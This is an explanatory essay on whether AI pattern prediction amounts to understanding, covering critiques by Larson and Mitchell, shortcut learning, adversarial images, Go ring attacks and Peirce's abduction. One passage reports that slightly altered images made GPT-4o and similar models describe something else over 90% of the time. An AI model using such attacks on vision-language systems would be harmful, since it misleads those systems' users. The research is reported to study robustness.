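# Can pattern prediction amount to understanding? The critiques by Erik Larson and Melanie Mitchell, and the replies

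## What pattern prediction is, and what understanding could mean

Pattern prediction is the method behind most of today's artificial intelligence. Engineers collect many examples, fit a mathematical model to them, and use the model to produce likely outputs for new inputs. They have used this method to build programs that name the objects in a photograph, programs that play Go, and the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People have long disputed whether any of these programs understands anything.

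The computer scientists Erik Larson and Melanie Mitchell are well-known doubters that pattern prediction can amount to understanding. Each has written a book on the subject, and their reasons are quite different. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, is among those who disagree with them. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell reports his view that predicting the next word well requires an understanding of the world that the words describe. The disagreement is partly about what the machines do and partly about what "understand" means.

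### How prediction trains a system

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of one common scheme that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each piece with a number. The model takes in a sequence of these numbers and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and some current models have more than 200,000, according to *Words as Difference Makers* (Pietsch, 2026). To write an answer, the program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again.

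A neural network turns the input into the output. It consists of many layers of simple units joined by links of adjustable strength. These strengths are called weights, and GPT-3 had about 175 billion of them. Before training, the weights are arbitrary, so the model's probabilities are useless. Training consists of hiding the next token of a real text, having the model assign its probabilities, and calculating the loss, which measures how far off they were.

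Suppose the text reads "the street is wet because it rained", and the model has received everything up to "it". Pietsch gives the usual formula, which goes by the name of cross-entropy:

L = −Σ p(i) log q(i)

Here i runs over the vocabulary, q(i) is the probability the model gives token i, and p(i) is the true distribution. The text continues with "rained", so p is 1 for that token and 0 for all others, and the sum reduces to −log q("rained"). With natural logarithms, a model that gives "rained" a probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.51, and one that gives it 0.05 has a loss of 3.0. Spreading the probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary would give a loss of about 10.8, and assigning "rained" a probability of 1 would give a loss of 0.

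A separate program, the optimizer, then works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. Worse predictions produce bigger corrections. The network's last step turns a raw score for each token into a probability, and the slope of the loss with respect to the true token's score is that token's probability minus one. So "rained" gets an upward push of 0.95 if the model gave it a probability of 0.05, and a push of 0.4 if the model gave it 0.6.

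How the model divides the remaining probability between "snowed" and "banana" doesn't affect its loss on this one sentence, but it matters a great deal over a whole library, because other passages do continue with "snowed". A model reaches the lowest average loss when its probabilities match how often each continuation follows in each context. Nobody labels the text or supplies facts about weather. The network comes to encode whatever it does about rain and streets because doing so lowered the loss.

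Developers call this stage pretraining and take its loss seriously as a yardstick. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He prefers to state the loss as perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has left open. In the example above, perplexity is 1.7 for the better model and 20 for the worse one. OpenAI published the perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for the evaluation group METR that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

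But pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage of training, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In that stage, developers use human preferences and rewards for correct answers to shape the model further. "Next-token predictor" therefore accurately describes how a chatbot produces its output and the first stage of its training, but it leaves out the second stage.

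Image classifiers are trained by adjusting weights in the same way, but with a different target. The input is the pixels of a photograph, the output is a probability for each category on a fixed list, and the right answer is a label that somebody gave the photograph. Game-playing programs are trained on wins and losses instead of labels. The program plays many games, often against itself, and training makes the moves that led to wins more probable.

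Keller and Eisenmann argue that a system's simple goal does not show that it can only repeat patterns. They note that the designers choose the goal but cannot predict from the goal, the data and the network's design what the finished model will be able to do. Pietsch, a philosopher, accepts that language models work purely by induction, meaning reasoning from observed cases to a general pattern or to the next case, but he thinks the right sort of induction can achieve a lot. In his view, training compares huge numbers of contexts to find which words affect what follows, much as an experimenter varies one circumstance at a time. He argues that the model thereby recovers causal structure. A low loss shows that a model predicts well, but we cannot tell from it whether the model predicts "rained" from a memorised phrase or from some internal representation of weather.

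### Senses of understanding

In people, several different things usually come together under the name of understanding. Baking bread is a case where they separate.

A baker who works by feel has *understanding as ability* if she responds correctly across the full range of relevant situations, making good loaves in a cold kitchen, with weak flour, or in somebody else's oven. She may not know why dough rises, or may hold a false theory about it. A chemistry student has *understanding as having a model* if the student has an internal representation of how dough rises and uses it. Such a student knows that yeast turns sugar into carbon dioxide and that gluten traps the gas, and can work out from this what a night in the fridge will do to the dough, but may still bake badly. A customer who can neither bake nor explain baking has *understanding as grasp of meaning*, because for him the word "dough"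 is about the sticky stuff in the bowl. Somebody who knew no Hungarian but had memorised which answers follow which questions in a Hungarian baking manual would lack this kind of understanding, even if she passed the written exam.

Ability seems the easiest of these to test, because we can observe what a system does. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) uses the term "functional understanding" for something close to it, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, and credits language models with substantial abstraction and transfer. But any test covers only a sample of the "full range" of situations, and a system may do well on the sample by a method that fails elsewhere. Psychologists distinguish competence, or having an ability, from performance, or showing it on a particular test, and much of Mitchell's work concerns the gap between them.

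A system can have a model to varying degrees. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a series of levels. At the lowest, a network has internal features that work like concepts. At a higher level, it connects them into a picture of how the world happens to be, so that "Michael Jordan is a basketball player" reflects a stored link between two concepts, not just a probable string of words. At the highest, it has learned a principle that unifies many such facts.

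Human readers can apparently do without such a model some of the time. "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine until one tries to work out what it would mean. Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues use this example in *What does it mean to understand language?* (2025). They argue that the brain's language system alone reaches only a shallow understanding, a knowledge of how people talk about things. In their account, deep understanding requires passing the information to other brain regions, which build a model of the situation. One piece of evidence is that the language areas respond as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sensible sentence about walking a dog. Another is that severe damage to those areas can leave a person's grasp of concepts intact. They acknowledge that the proposal about passing information on is still a hypothesis. They compare shallow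 understanding to early language models such as GPT-2, but this doesn't imply that later models have only shallow understanding.

The standard worry about whether a system grasps meaning predates language models. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every word leads only to more words. On this view, set out in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), symbols gain meaning only when they connect at some point to something outside language, such as perception or dealings with the physical and social world. If so, a system could answer every question about bread correctly and still not be talking about bread. Whether any test of behaviour could reveal the difference is disputed.

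There is also *felt understanding*, the conscious experience of something making sense. A machine might lack it while having all the rest, and there is no agreed way to check. Neither critic's main argument depends on it. Larson has said he deliberately kept questions about what a mind is out of his book because he wanted an argument that would work for computer scientists. Mitchell mentions in The Yale Review that language models have no body, no sense of self and no concern about consequences. But her evidence consists of errors the systems make and flaws in the tests they pass, and it holds whatever one thinks about machine consciousness.

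### Turing's test

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, hoped to avoid such definitions. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) began with the question "Can machines think?" He remarked that answering it from the ordinary use of the words would amount to taking an opinion poll, and he replaced the question with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the version that became known as the Turing test, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a human being.

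Conversation suited the purpose because it can cover almost any subject, and Turing's sample questions run from poetry to chess. He compared the game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his imagined example, the machine has written a sonnet that opens with Shakespeare's line about a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests that "a winter's day" would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing took ability, tested by follow-up questions that nobody could prepare for, as sufficient evidence. He granted that consciousness was mysterious but did not think one had to solve that mystery first.

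Machines have since done well at the short form of the game. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) found that in five-minute conversations, interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual human. They took ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, for the human 23% of the time. GPT-4.5 had instructions to adopt a humanlike persona, and a review of earlier trials in *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) found that success depends heavily on such instructions. The paper also notes that the figures of five minutes and 70%, often mistaken for part of Turing's criterion, come from his prediction about the end of the twentieth century.

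The time allowed also matters. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, 2025) removed the time limit, and only one participant mistook the language model for a person. Participants needed more than five minutes to decide. The trial used a model of the GPT-4 generation, so it shows little about current systems, but it suggests that a brief chat between strangers is a much weaker test than the oral examination Turing described.

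Both critics think the Turing test led people astray. Larson traces the mistake to an earlier change in Turing's thinking. In the Mind Matters interview *Did Alan Turing's Change of Heart Set AI on the Wrong Path?*, he says that in the 1930s Turing distinguished ingenuity, the working out of a piece of mathematics, from insight, the non-mechanical sense of which parts are worth working on. By 1950, Larson argues, Turing had dropped insight and reduced intelligence to problem-solving, and the field followed him. Mitchell, more mildly, told Communications of the ACM that the whole idea of the test "has been taken too literally".

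### The two critics

Erik Larson is a computer scientist who founded two companies with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and has worked on getting computers to process human language, according to COSM's *Erik Larson*. His doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin dealt with the philosophy of computer science. His book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* came out in 2021, before ChatGPT. The myth in its title is that human-level AI is inevitable, as the review in The Wire Science notes, and Larson does not claim to show that it is impossible.

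Larson claims that present methods cannot lead to human-level AI because they perform induction, while ordinary thinking depends on abduction, which is reasoning from a surprising observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. Someone who sees a wet street under a clear sky and wonders whether a pipe has burst is doing abduction. Larson told Mind Matters that nobody has a clue how to program it.

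Mitchell is a professor at the Santa Fe Institute and has worked on analogy since the 1980s. With the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, she developed Copycat, a program that solves analogy puzzles made of strings of letters. One of their 1990 papers is titled *The emergence of understanding in a computer model of concepts and analogy-making*, so she probably doesn't think machines are inherently incapable of understanding. Her book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* appeared in 2019, and she has continued to test new systems since. Two of her papers on how to evaluate abstract reasoning are due at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026.

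Larson's claim covers every system trained by induction, including those nobody has built yet. If inductive training cannot yield abduction, a larger model or a higher test score won't change that. One clear case of abduction by such a system would refute his claim, if people could agree on what counts as one. Mitchell's claim, by contrast, rests on experiments with particular systems. She infers from their odd and inconsistent errors that whatever internal models they have "are not like ours". A later system that stopped making such errors would weaken this inference, but no single result would overturn it. Her conclusions also depend on the quality of the tests, and she writes in The Yale Review that AI researchers, herself included, are still struggling to design effective ones.

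## Image classifiers and game-playing programs, 2012 to 2021: Mitchell's case that skill is not understanding

Most of the systems Mitchell discussed in her 2019 book named objects in photographs or played games, some of them better than people. She argued that they still failed in ways that a person with the relevant concepts would not. How much these failures prove depends on exactly what failed and under what conditions, and retellings often leave those details out.

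### From pixels to a label

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, described a network that took in pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. With three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, that makes 150,528 numbers. The output was a probability for each of 1,000 categories, such as "leopard" or "container ship". (Sutskever is the same researcher who later argued that predicting the next word well requires understanding.)

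The network was convolutional, which means that its early layers apply the same small grid of weights, a filter, to every part of the picture. At each position the program multiplies the pixels by the weights and adds up the results. Take a filter with just three weights, −1, 0 and 1. On three neighbouring pixels with brightness 10, 10 and 200 it gives 190, and on three equally bright pixels it gives 0, so it responds to an edge between dark and light. Filters in the next layer work on the outputs of the first, so they can respond to combinations of edges, such as a corner or a patch of fur. Some layers keep only the largest response in each neighbourhood, which makes the exact position of an edge matter less. The last layers combine the responses from the whole picture into a score z for each category, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

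p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j))

A network learns its filters during training, without anyone designing them. The network of Krizhevsky and colleagues was trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs from a collection called ImageNet. It had five convolutional layers, three further layers and about 60 million weights. In 2012 a version of it won the annual ImageNet contest with a "top-5" error of 15.3%, meaning the right label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test pictures. The runner-up's error was 26.2%.

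Most earlier entrants had worked out by hand which features of a picture their programs should measure. Within a few years nearly all of them had switched to deep networks, and by 2015 the winner's error rate was 3.6%. One person, who labelled 1,500 pictures, had an error rate of 5.1%, and on the strength of that comparison headlines said that computers now saw better than people.

Mitchell accepted the classifiers' scores but disputed the headlines about them. In Mitchell (2020), *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI*, a summary of a workshop she had helped to organise, she reports that networks were close to human level on ImageNet's tasks but far below it at recognising objects in general. She also objected that the contest did not show what in a picture had led to its label. She made the same complaint about face recognition on Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of x*, where she joked that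 the only explanation available for such a program's answer is the billions of numbers it has just computed.

### Right answers from the wrong features

Mitchell uses the term *brittleness* for the usual problem, errors in situations that differ from the training data. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell 2021) explains that networks make these errors because they learn *shortcuts*, statistical associations that give right answers for the wrong reasons. Mitchell had seen a simple case in her own group. Her student Will Landecker trained a network to tell photographs with an animal from photographs without one, and it did well. He then found that it relied largely on blurred backgrounds, which are common in animal photographs because photographers tend to focus on the animal.

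In a better-known medical case, Andre Esteva and colleagues trained a network in 2017 on about 129,000 clinical images, and it distinguished cancerous from harmless skin lesions about as well as 21 dermatologists. A year later, members of the same group wrote that their algorithm was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph had a ruler in it. Doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them, so rulers appeared more often in the training images of cancerous lesions. The group did not report how large the effect was.

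Julia Winkler and colleagues measured a similar shortcut in 2019. They tested a commercially available network on 23 melanomas and 107 harmless moles, with and without the purple ink that surgeons use to mark skin. Without ink, it raised 17 false alarms among the 107 moles, and with ink, 58. When they cropped the pictures to remove the ink and the surrounding skin, only 3 false alarms remained. The network had evidently learned more than the shortcut, since it could tell moles from melanomas by their appearance, but it also gave heavy weight to the ink, which no dermatologist would count as a symptom.

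Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported a stranger failure in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013). They changed the pixels of photographs by amounts too small to notice, and networks that had classified the originals correctly now gave absurd labels, such as "ostrich" for a school bus. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues found a quick recipe for such adversarial images a year later. The attacker does to the pixels what the optimizer does to the weights, but in reverse, moving every pixel value by a fixed small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss L:

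x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original picture and ∇ₓL is the list of slopes, one for each pixel value. In Goodfellow and colleagues' best-known example, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%, though the two pictures look the same. They explained the error as many small changes adding up. If a unit in the network multiplies n values by weights of average size m, then shifting each value by ε in the worst direction changes the sum by εmn, and n can exceed 100,000. Random noise of the same strength does little, because its effects mostly cancel.

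The classifier may still have learned something real about pandas, as Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). In the simplest case there are two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and a feature f is any number computed from a picture x. The feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, so that E[y·f(x)] is above zero. It is *robustly* useful if it still does so after the worst small change δ to each picture, so that E[min y·f(x+δ)] is above zero. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that photographs are full of features that are useful but not robust. People can't see these features, but a network trained to lower its loss will use them.

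To test this, they took small photographs in ten categories and altered each one imperceptibly so that a trained network would give it a randomly chosen label. They then filed the picture under that label. To a person the resulting collection was nonsense, with frogs labelled as trucks and ships as cats. They trained a new network only on this collection and tested it on ordinary, unaltered photographs. It classified 63% of them correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The pictures labelled "truck" had in common an invisible pattern created by the alterations, so that pattern must carry real information about trucks.

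This refutes the view that adversarial errors are mere noise. It weakens Mitchell's conclusion less, because she argued that such errors show the systems are not understanding their data "in the human sense". If a classifier recognises trucks partly by patterns that no human can see, its concept of a truck differs from ours. The reply does usefully distinguish these patterns from cues that depend on how the data was collected. The patterns still help identify trucks in new photographs of the same kind, whereas a ruler next to a mole stops being informative once someone measures every patient's moles.

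Defenders also point out that people have illusions. Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people pairs of subtly altered photographs and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the one altered to look like a cat to a machine more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. So human vision is slightly sensitive to the same patterns. But a slight bias in a forced choice is a much weaker effect than a classifier confidently labeling a panda a gibbon, and the comparison mainly shows that the difference is one of degree.

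### Rare situations on the road

In her book, Mitchell stresses the "long tail" of driving, the huge number of situations that are each very unlikely, some of which a driver will eventually meet. Training data contain plenty of red lights but few or no examples of any particular rare situation. She mentions reports from 2016 that Teslas on Autopilot were confusing lane markings with lines of salt that road crews had laid before a snowstorm. In the same year, one of Google's cars moved left to avoid some sandbags and hit a bus that it had predicted would give way. This example is weaker than it looks, because the human safety driver had also expected the bus to give way.

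Missed forecasts about self-driving cars supported her. *The Guardian* had predicted in 2015 that from 2020 people would be permanent back-seat drivers, and as Mitchell recounts, Elon Musk promised in 2019 that there would be over a million fully self-driving cars within a year. But by 2025 Waymo, Google's sister company, was carrying paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Its success shows that engineers could get much further with rare situations than the record up to 2021 suggested. It is not evidence that a network trained on video alone can handle those situations, because Waymo's cars have detailed maps, several kinds of sensor and remote staff to consult when a scene is confusing.

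### Breakout with the paddle moved

In Breakout, a video game from the 1970s, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The London company DeepMind built a program called DQN that learned this and 48 other Atari games from the pixels and the score alone. For each possible action, DQN's network estimates how many points will follow, counting later points for less. After each move, training shifts the estimate towards the points just won plus the network's highest estimate for the new situation. On Breakout, DQN averaged about 400 points, compared with about 32 for DeepMind's professional human tester.

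Does a program that plays like this know what a paddle is? Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, tested the question by changing the game. The program they tested was A3C, a successor to DQN from the same company. They trained it on ordinary Breakout and then, with no further training, had it play versions in which the ball and paddle behaved as before but the layout differed. In one, the paddle sat a few pixels higher. They compared A3C with their own system, which they had trained on a miniature version of the game. These are the average scores, where a dropped ball costs points:

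| Version of the game | A3C, pixels only | A3C, pixels and object labels | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | not reported | not reported | 36.3 |
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Target that moves when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

A person who had played the standard game would hardly notice the higher paddle. With the paddle raised, A3C's scores were very low and varied widely, with a standard deviation of 20 for the pixels-only version. In another test, some colours of brick gave a point and others took one away. Kansky and colleagues put all the bricks that gave a point on one side, but A3C showed no preference for that side.

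The study does not prove that a tiny change destroys a superhuman player's skill, though people often cite it as if it did. There is no score for A3C on the standard game, so we can't tell how well it played before the change. A3C also trained on only 200,000 frames, whereas DeepMind had trained DQN on 50 million. And the experimenters worked for Vicarious, the company developing the rival system. However, *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022) supports the general finding. It tested programs that were expert at one variant of Breakout on other variants, without further training. Depending on the pair of variants, they achieved anything from a few per cent to most of a specialist's score.

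The Schema Network bears on the larger question because it also learned by prediction. In training, it found short rules that predict where each object will be in the next frame, for instance that a ball touching the paddle will move upwards. It then worked backwards from a reward to the actions that would produce it. The rules held in every version of the game, so it had nothing new to learn when the paddle moved. A3C had learned which actions lead to reward in which pictures, and that changes with the layout. It seems to matter more here what a system predicts than whether it predicts. The Schema Network did have help, since the experimenters supplied the objects ready-made and the game had no randomness. In one set of tests, A3C got labels for the same kinds of object, which helped with the higher paddle and the juggling but not with the wall or the moving target.

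The defenders' simplest explanation is that A3C had only ever played with the paddle at one height, so nothing in its training required it to learn about the paddle separately from its height. Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI tested the idea in 2019 with 16 games whose levels a program generates at random. Agents trained on a few levels did badly on new ones. Agents trained on many did much better, though in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels before they played new levels as well as familiar ones. Narrow training seems to explain much of the narrow skill, but it is harder to explain why agents need so many levels when a person needs only one.

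### Superhuman Go and the ring of stones

Go was a harder test. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of the opponent's stones by filling the last empty point next to it. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Lee later called such programs an "entity that cannot be defeated", as Tseng (2023) notes in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*.

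Mitchell objected in her book that AlphaGo could do nothing but play Go. Parents send children to chess clubs partly in the hope that they will learn to think ahead in general. But AlphaGo's skill would not have carried over even to a simple variant of Go without retraining. DeepMind's next system, AlphaZero, learned chess, the Japanese game shogi and Go by one general method, but with a separately trained network for each game.

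That left open whether the program at least understood Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* using KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary practiced against a frozen copy of KataGo and could consult KataGo's network to predict its replies. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary then won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo playing at a strength well above the best humans, but the adversary itself lost to human amateurs.

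The adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. A competent human player would see the danger and save the stones. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Searching further ahead helped KataGo only somewhat, and the adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start.

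One reply is that KataGo couldn't learn during the attack, while a person who lost this way twice would be on guard. KataGo's developers did add ring positions to its training, and the original adversary stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested such defences. Against a May 2024 version of KataGo trained on many ring positions, a new adversary using a larger ring won 56% of games, even when KataGo searched deeply. The researchers also ran nine rounds in which an adversary and a defender trained against each other in turn. A new adversary trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing beat the final defender in 81% of games, but won only 4% when the defender searched eight times as many positions. To check whether convolution was to blame, they also built a Go program on a transformer, the type of network behind language models.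 A ring attack beat it in 78% of games.

The rings differ only slightly to human players, who can easily defend against all of them. The retrained programs handled the rings from training and failed on others. This is probably the strongest evidence in this early debate, because KataGo wasn't weak, undertrained or responding to patterns people can't see, and the attacker made only legal moves. By the standard of *understanding as ability*, KataGo understood Go in almost every position that arises in ordinary play, but it did not understand how to tell when a ring of stones is in danger.

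Narrow training again explains part of the failure. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a post about this research, points out that rings are rare when a program plays against itself, so it has too little data to learn them well. KataGo's developer suggested that its network had learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which works on most shapes but fails on large ones. Both explanations seem plausible, and both imply that the program relied on a good approximation, whereas a person would use a rule. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might still fix the problem.

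Go programs remain far ahead of human players in ordinary play. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reports that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo in July 2026. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 reports in *AI大戰* that Shin won two games to one with a two-stone head start, which by KataGo's own estimate gave him a 99% chance of winning at the outset.

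### What people bring to a situation

Mitchell attributes all this to knowledge that people bring to a new situation and machines lack. The phrase "barrier of meaning" comes from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who wondered in 1986 whether AI would ever break through it. Mitchell lists what the workshop's thirty participants thought accompanies understanding in people and animals. Infants have, or soon develop, an intuitive physics, which is a sense of how objects behave and affect each other. They also have an intuitive psychology, an early sense of what other people want and what communication is for. People build abstractions on this foundation and apply them to new cases by analogy.

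One participant suggested a test for whether a machine has the concept of jumping. It should jump when told to, point out who else is jumping, act out a jump with two fingers, avoid hitting the ceiling, and jump gently when people are near. A classifier that labels photographs "jumping" can do at most one of these things. Mitchell has worked on analogy since Copycat and gives it a central place. In a talk summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021), she tentatively described intelligence as involving a model of oneself and one's surroundings that one can run forward to make predictions, and the ability to act on the world and apply lessons from one case to another that is relevantly similar.

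This account fits the failures well. Somebody with intuitive physics sees a ball and a paddle in Breakout at any height, and somebody with intuitive psychology asks what the driver of the bus is likely to do. But the account goes beyond the evidence as an explanation. The experiments show that the systems failed where people succeed, and we know that people have this knowledge, but it doesn't follow that a machine needs the same knowledge or must have it before training starts. The Schema Network supports Mitchell on the value of objects and causes, but it learned its causal rules from data. Mitchell herself says in both papers that researchers were still debating whether more data and more layers would be enough or something more fundamental was missing.

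### Four fallacies

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* focuses on the people who make forecasts about AI rather than on the machines. Mitchell argues that four mistaken assumptions keep making these forecasters overconfident. Five years later, some of the four have held up better than others.

Mitchell criticises the assumption that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence, so that every advance on some task is a first step towards general intelligence. She takes this criticism from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose brother compared the assumption to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. It is a fair description of the excitement over AlphaGo. But Mitchell also applies it to the claim that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence, and that claim now looks about right, since developers arrived at far more general systems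 by enlarging and further training the same kind of model. The fallacy is real, but we can't tell from her warning which systems are steps towards general intelligence and which aren't.

Mitchell's criticism of the assumption that what is easy for people is easy for machines, and what is hard for people is hard for machines, holds up better. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could play checkers at an adult level but could not match a one-year-old at perception and movement. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, by contrast, suggested in 2016 that AI could probably soon automate any mental task that takes a person under a second. Mitchell is right that how much effort a task takes us is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine, but this also means we have little reason to expect that something easy for us will stay hard for machines. Her own list of the hardest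 things included carrying on a conversation, which machines now do well enough to pass for human in a five-minute test.

Mitchell's best point draws on what the computer scientist Drew McDermott called wishful mnemonics. A programmer who names a procedure "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what needed proving, and McDermott advised calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anybody was still convinced. Mitchell applies this to benchmarks. After machines beat the human score on one called General Language Understanding Evaluation, a headline announced that Microsoft's model had outperformed humans at understanding language. Human scores on such benchmarks typically came from paid online workers, and many of the benchmarks contained shortcuts. Her argument is as good now as it was in 2021, because it doesn't depend on what machines can do. It shows that the name of a test is no evidence that a machine has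 an ability, but it can't show that the machine lacks it.

The claim that intelligence is not all in the brain seems the weakest of the four as an argument about machines. Mitchell cites evidence that human thought uses the systems for perception and movement, and that even abstract ideas rely on bodily metaphors, as when we greet somebody "warmly". She concludes that it is "not at all clear" that intelligence can be separated from emotions, desires and a sense of self. But evidence about how people think doesn't settle how anything else could, and she had called these ideas controversial in her 2020 article. Language models have since acquired a wide range of abilities without bodies, which counts against the view that a body is necessary for *understanding as ability* but leaves open whether one is necessary for *understanding as grasp of meaning*.

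### Image models with wider training

If narrow training caused the failures of the early classifiers, wider training should reduce them. OpenAI's CLIP, released in early 2021, was a good test of this. Alec Radford and colleagues trained it to match 400 million pictures from the internet with the text that accompanied them. Without training on ImageNet's labels, CLIP got 76% of the ImageNet test pictures right, the same as a standard network that had trained on those labels. On sketches of the same objects, however, the standard network fell to 25% and CLIP only to 60%. On photographs of household objects in odd positions and places, the standard network scored 33% and CLIP 72%. Much of the brittleness that Mitchell described therefore came from the training data and the task, and could be reduced without innate knowledge.

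CLIP's developers photographed an apple, and CLIP correctly labelled it a Granny Smith. When they stuck a handwritten note reading "iPod" on the apple, CLIP labelled it "iPod" with 99.7% confidence.

By 2025 the leading chatbots could describe an image in detail and answer questions about it. That year, in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, An Vo and colleagues tested five of them, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They altered pictures of familiar things, giving a dog five legs or the Adidas logo four stripes, and asked the models to count the legs or stripes. Across seven kinds of picture the models averaged 17% correct, and about three quarters of their wrong answers would have been right for the normal version. Telling the models to check again, or to rely only on the image, raised the average by about two percentage points. This looks like the long tail again, with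 strong expectations about familiar things overriding what the picture shows.

Adversarial images also still worked. In another 2025 study, Zhaoyi Li and colleagues altered pictures slightly so that a model would describe something else, and reported success rates above 90% against GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1. They prepared the pictures on other networks, without access to the insides of these models, so different networks must still share some features that people don't use. Developers have since released stronger models, and some of these figures have probably improved. Further training can also teach a model to count legs without much change in how it processes images, so a better score on that test would mean little unless the model also did well on kinds of altered pictures it hadn't been trained on.

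## Larson's argument from kinds of inference, 2021

Unlike Mitchell, Larson was sure that more data and bigger networks could not fix the failures of machine learning. His argument in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* rests on an account of inference from the American philosopher and logician Charles Sanders Peirce (d. 1914). The argument is hard to judge without knowing Peirce's three terms.

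### Deduction, induction and abduction

TechTalks' *Abductive inference*, an article based on an interview with Larson, uses an example to explain what he thinks machines lack. A woman leaves her house and finds the street wet. She first thinks of rain, but the sky is clear and the pavement beside the road is dry. Then she sees a street-cleaning tanker parked nearby and concludes that it washed the road.

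Peirce at first presented the kinds of inference as three ways of arranging the same three statements:

| Kind | Given | Concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Roads that the tanker washes get wet. The tanker washed this road. | This road is wet. |
| Induction | The tanker washed this road and several others. All of them are wet. | Roads that the tanker washes get wet. |
| Abduction | This road is wet. Roads that the tanker washes get wet. | The tanker washed this road. |

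Only deduction guarantees its conclusion. The inductive conclusion is false if the tanker sometimes drives with an empty tank, and the abductive one is false if a pipe burst and the tanker happened to be there.

Peirce later treated abduction as the stage of inquiry at which people think of hypotheses. He called it the only logical operation that "introduces any new idea", according to Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*. His formula is roughly that if somebody observes a surprising fact C, and C would be unsurprising if A were true, then there is reason to suspect A. Deduction and induction come afterwards. The woman can deduce that the next road on the tanker's route should be wet too, walk round the corner to look, and trust her hypothesis more with each wet road she finds.

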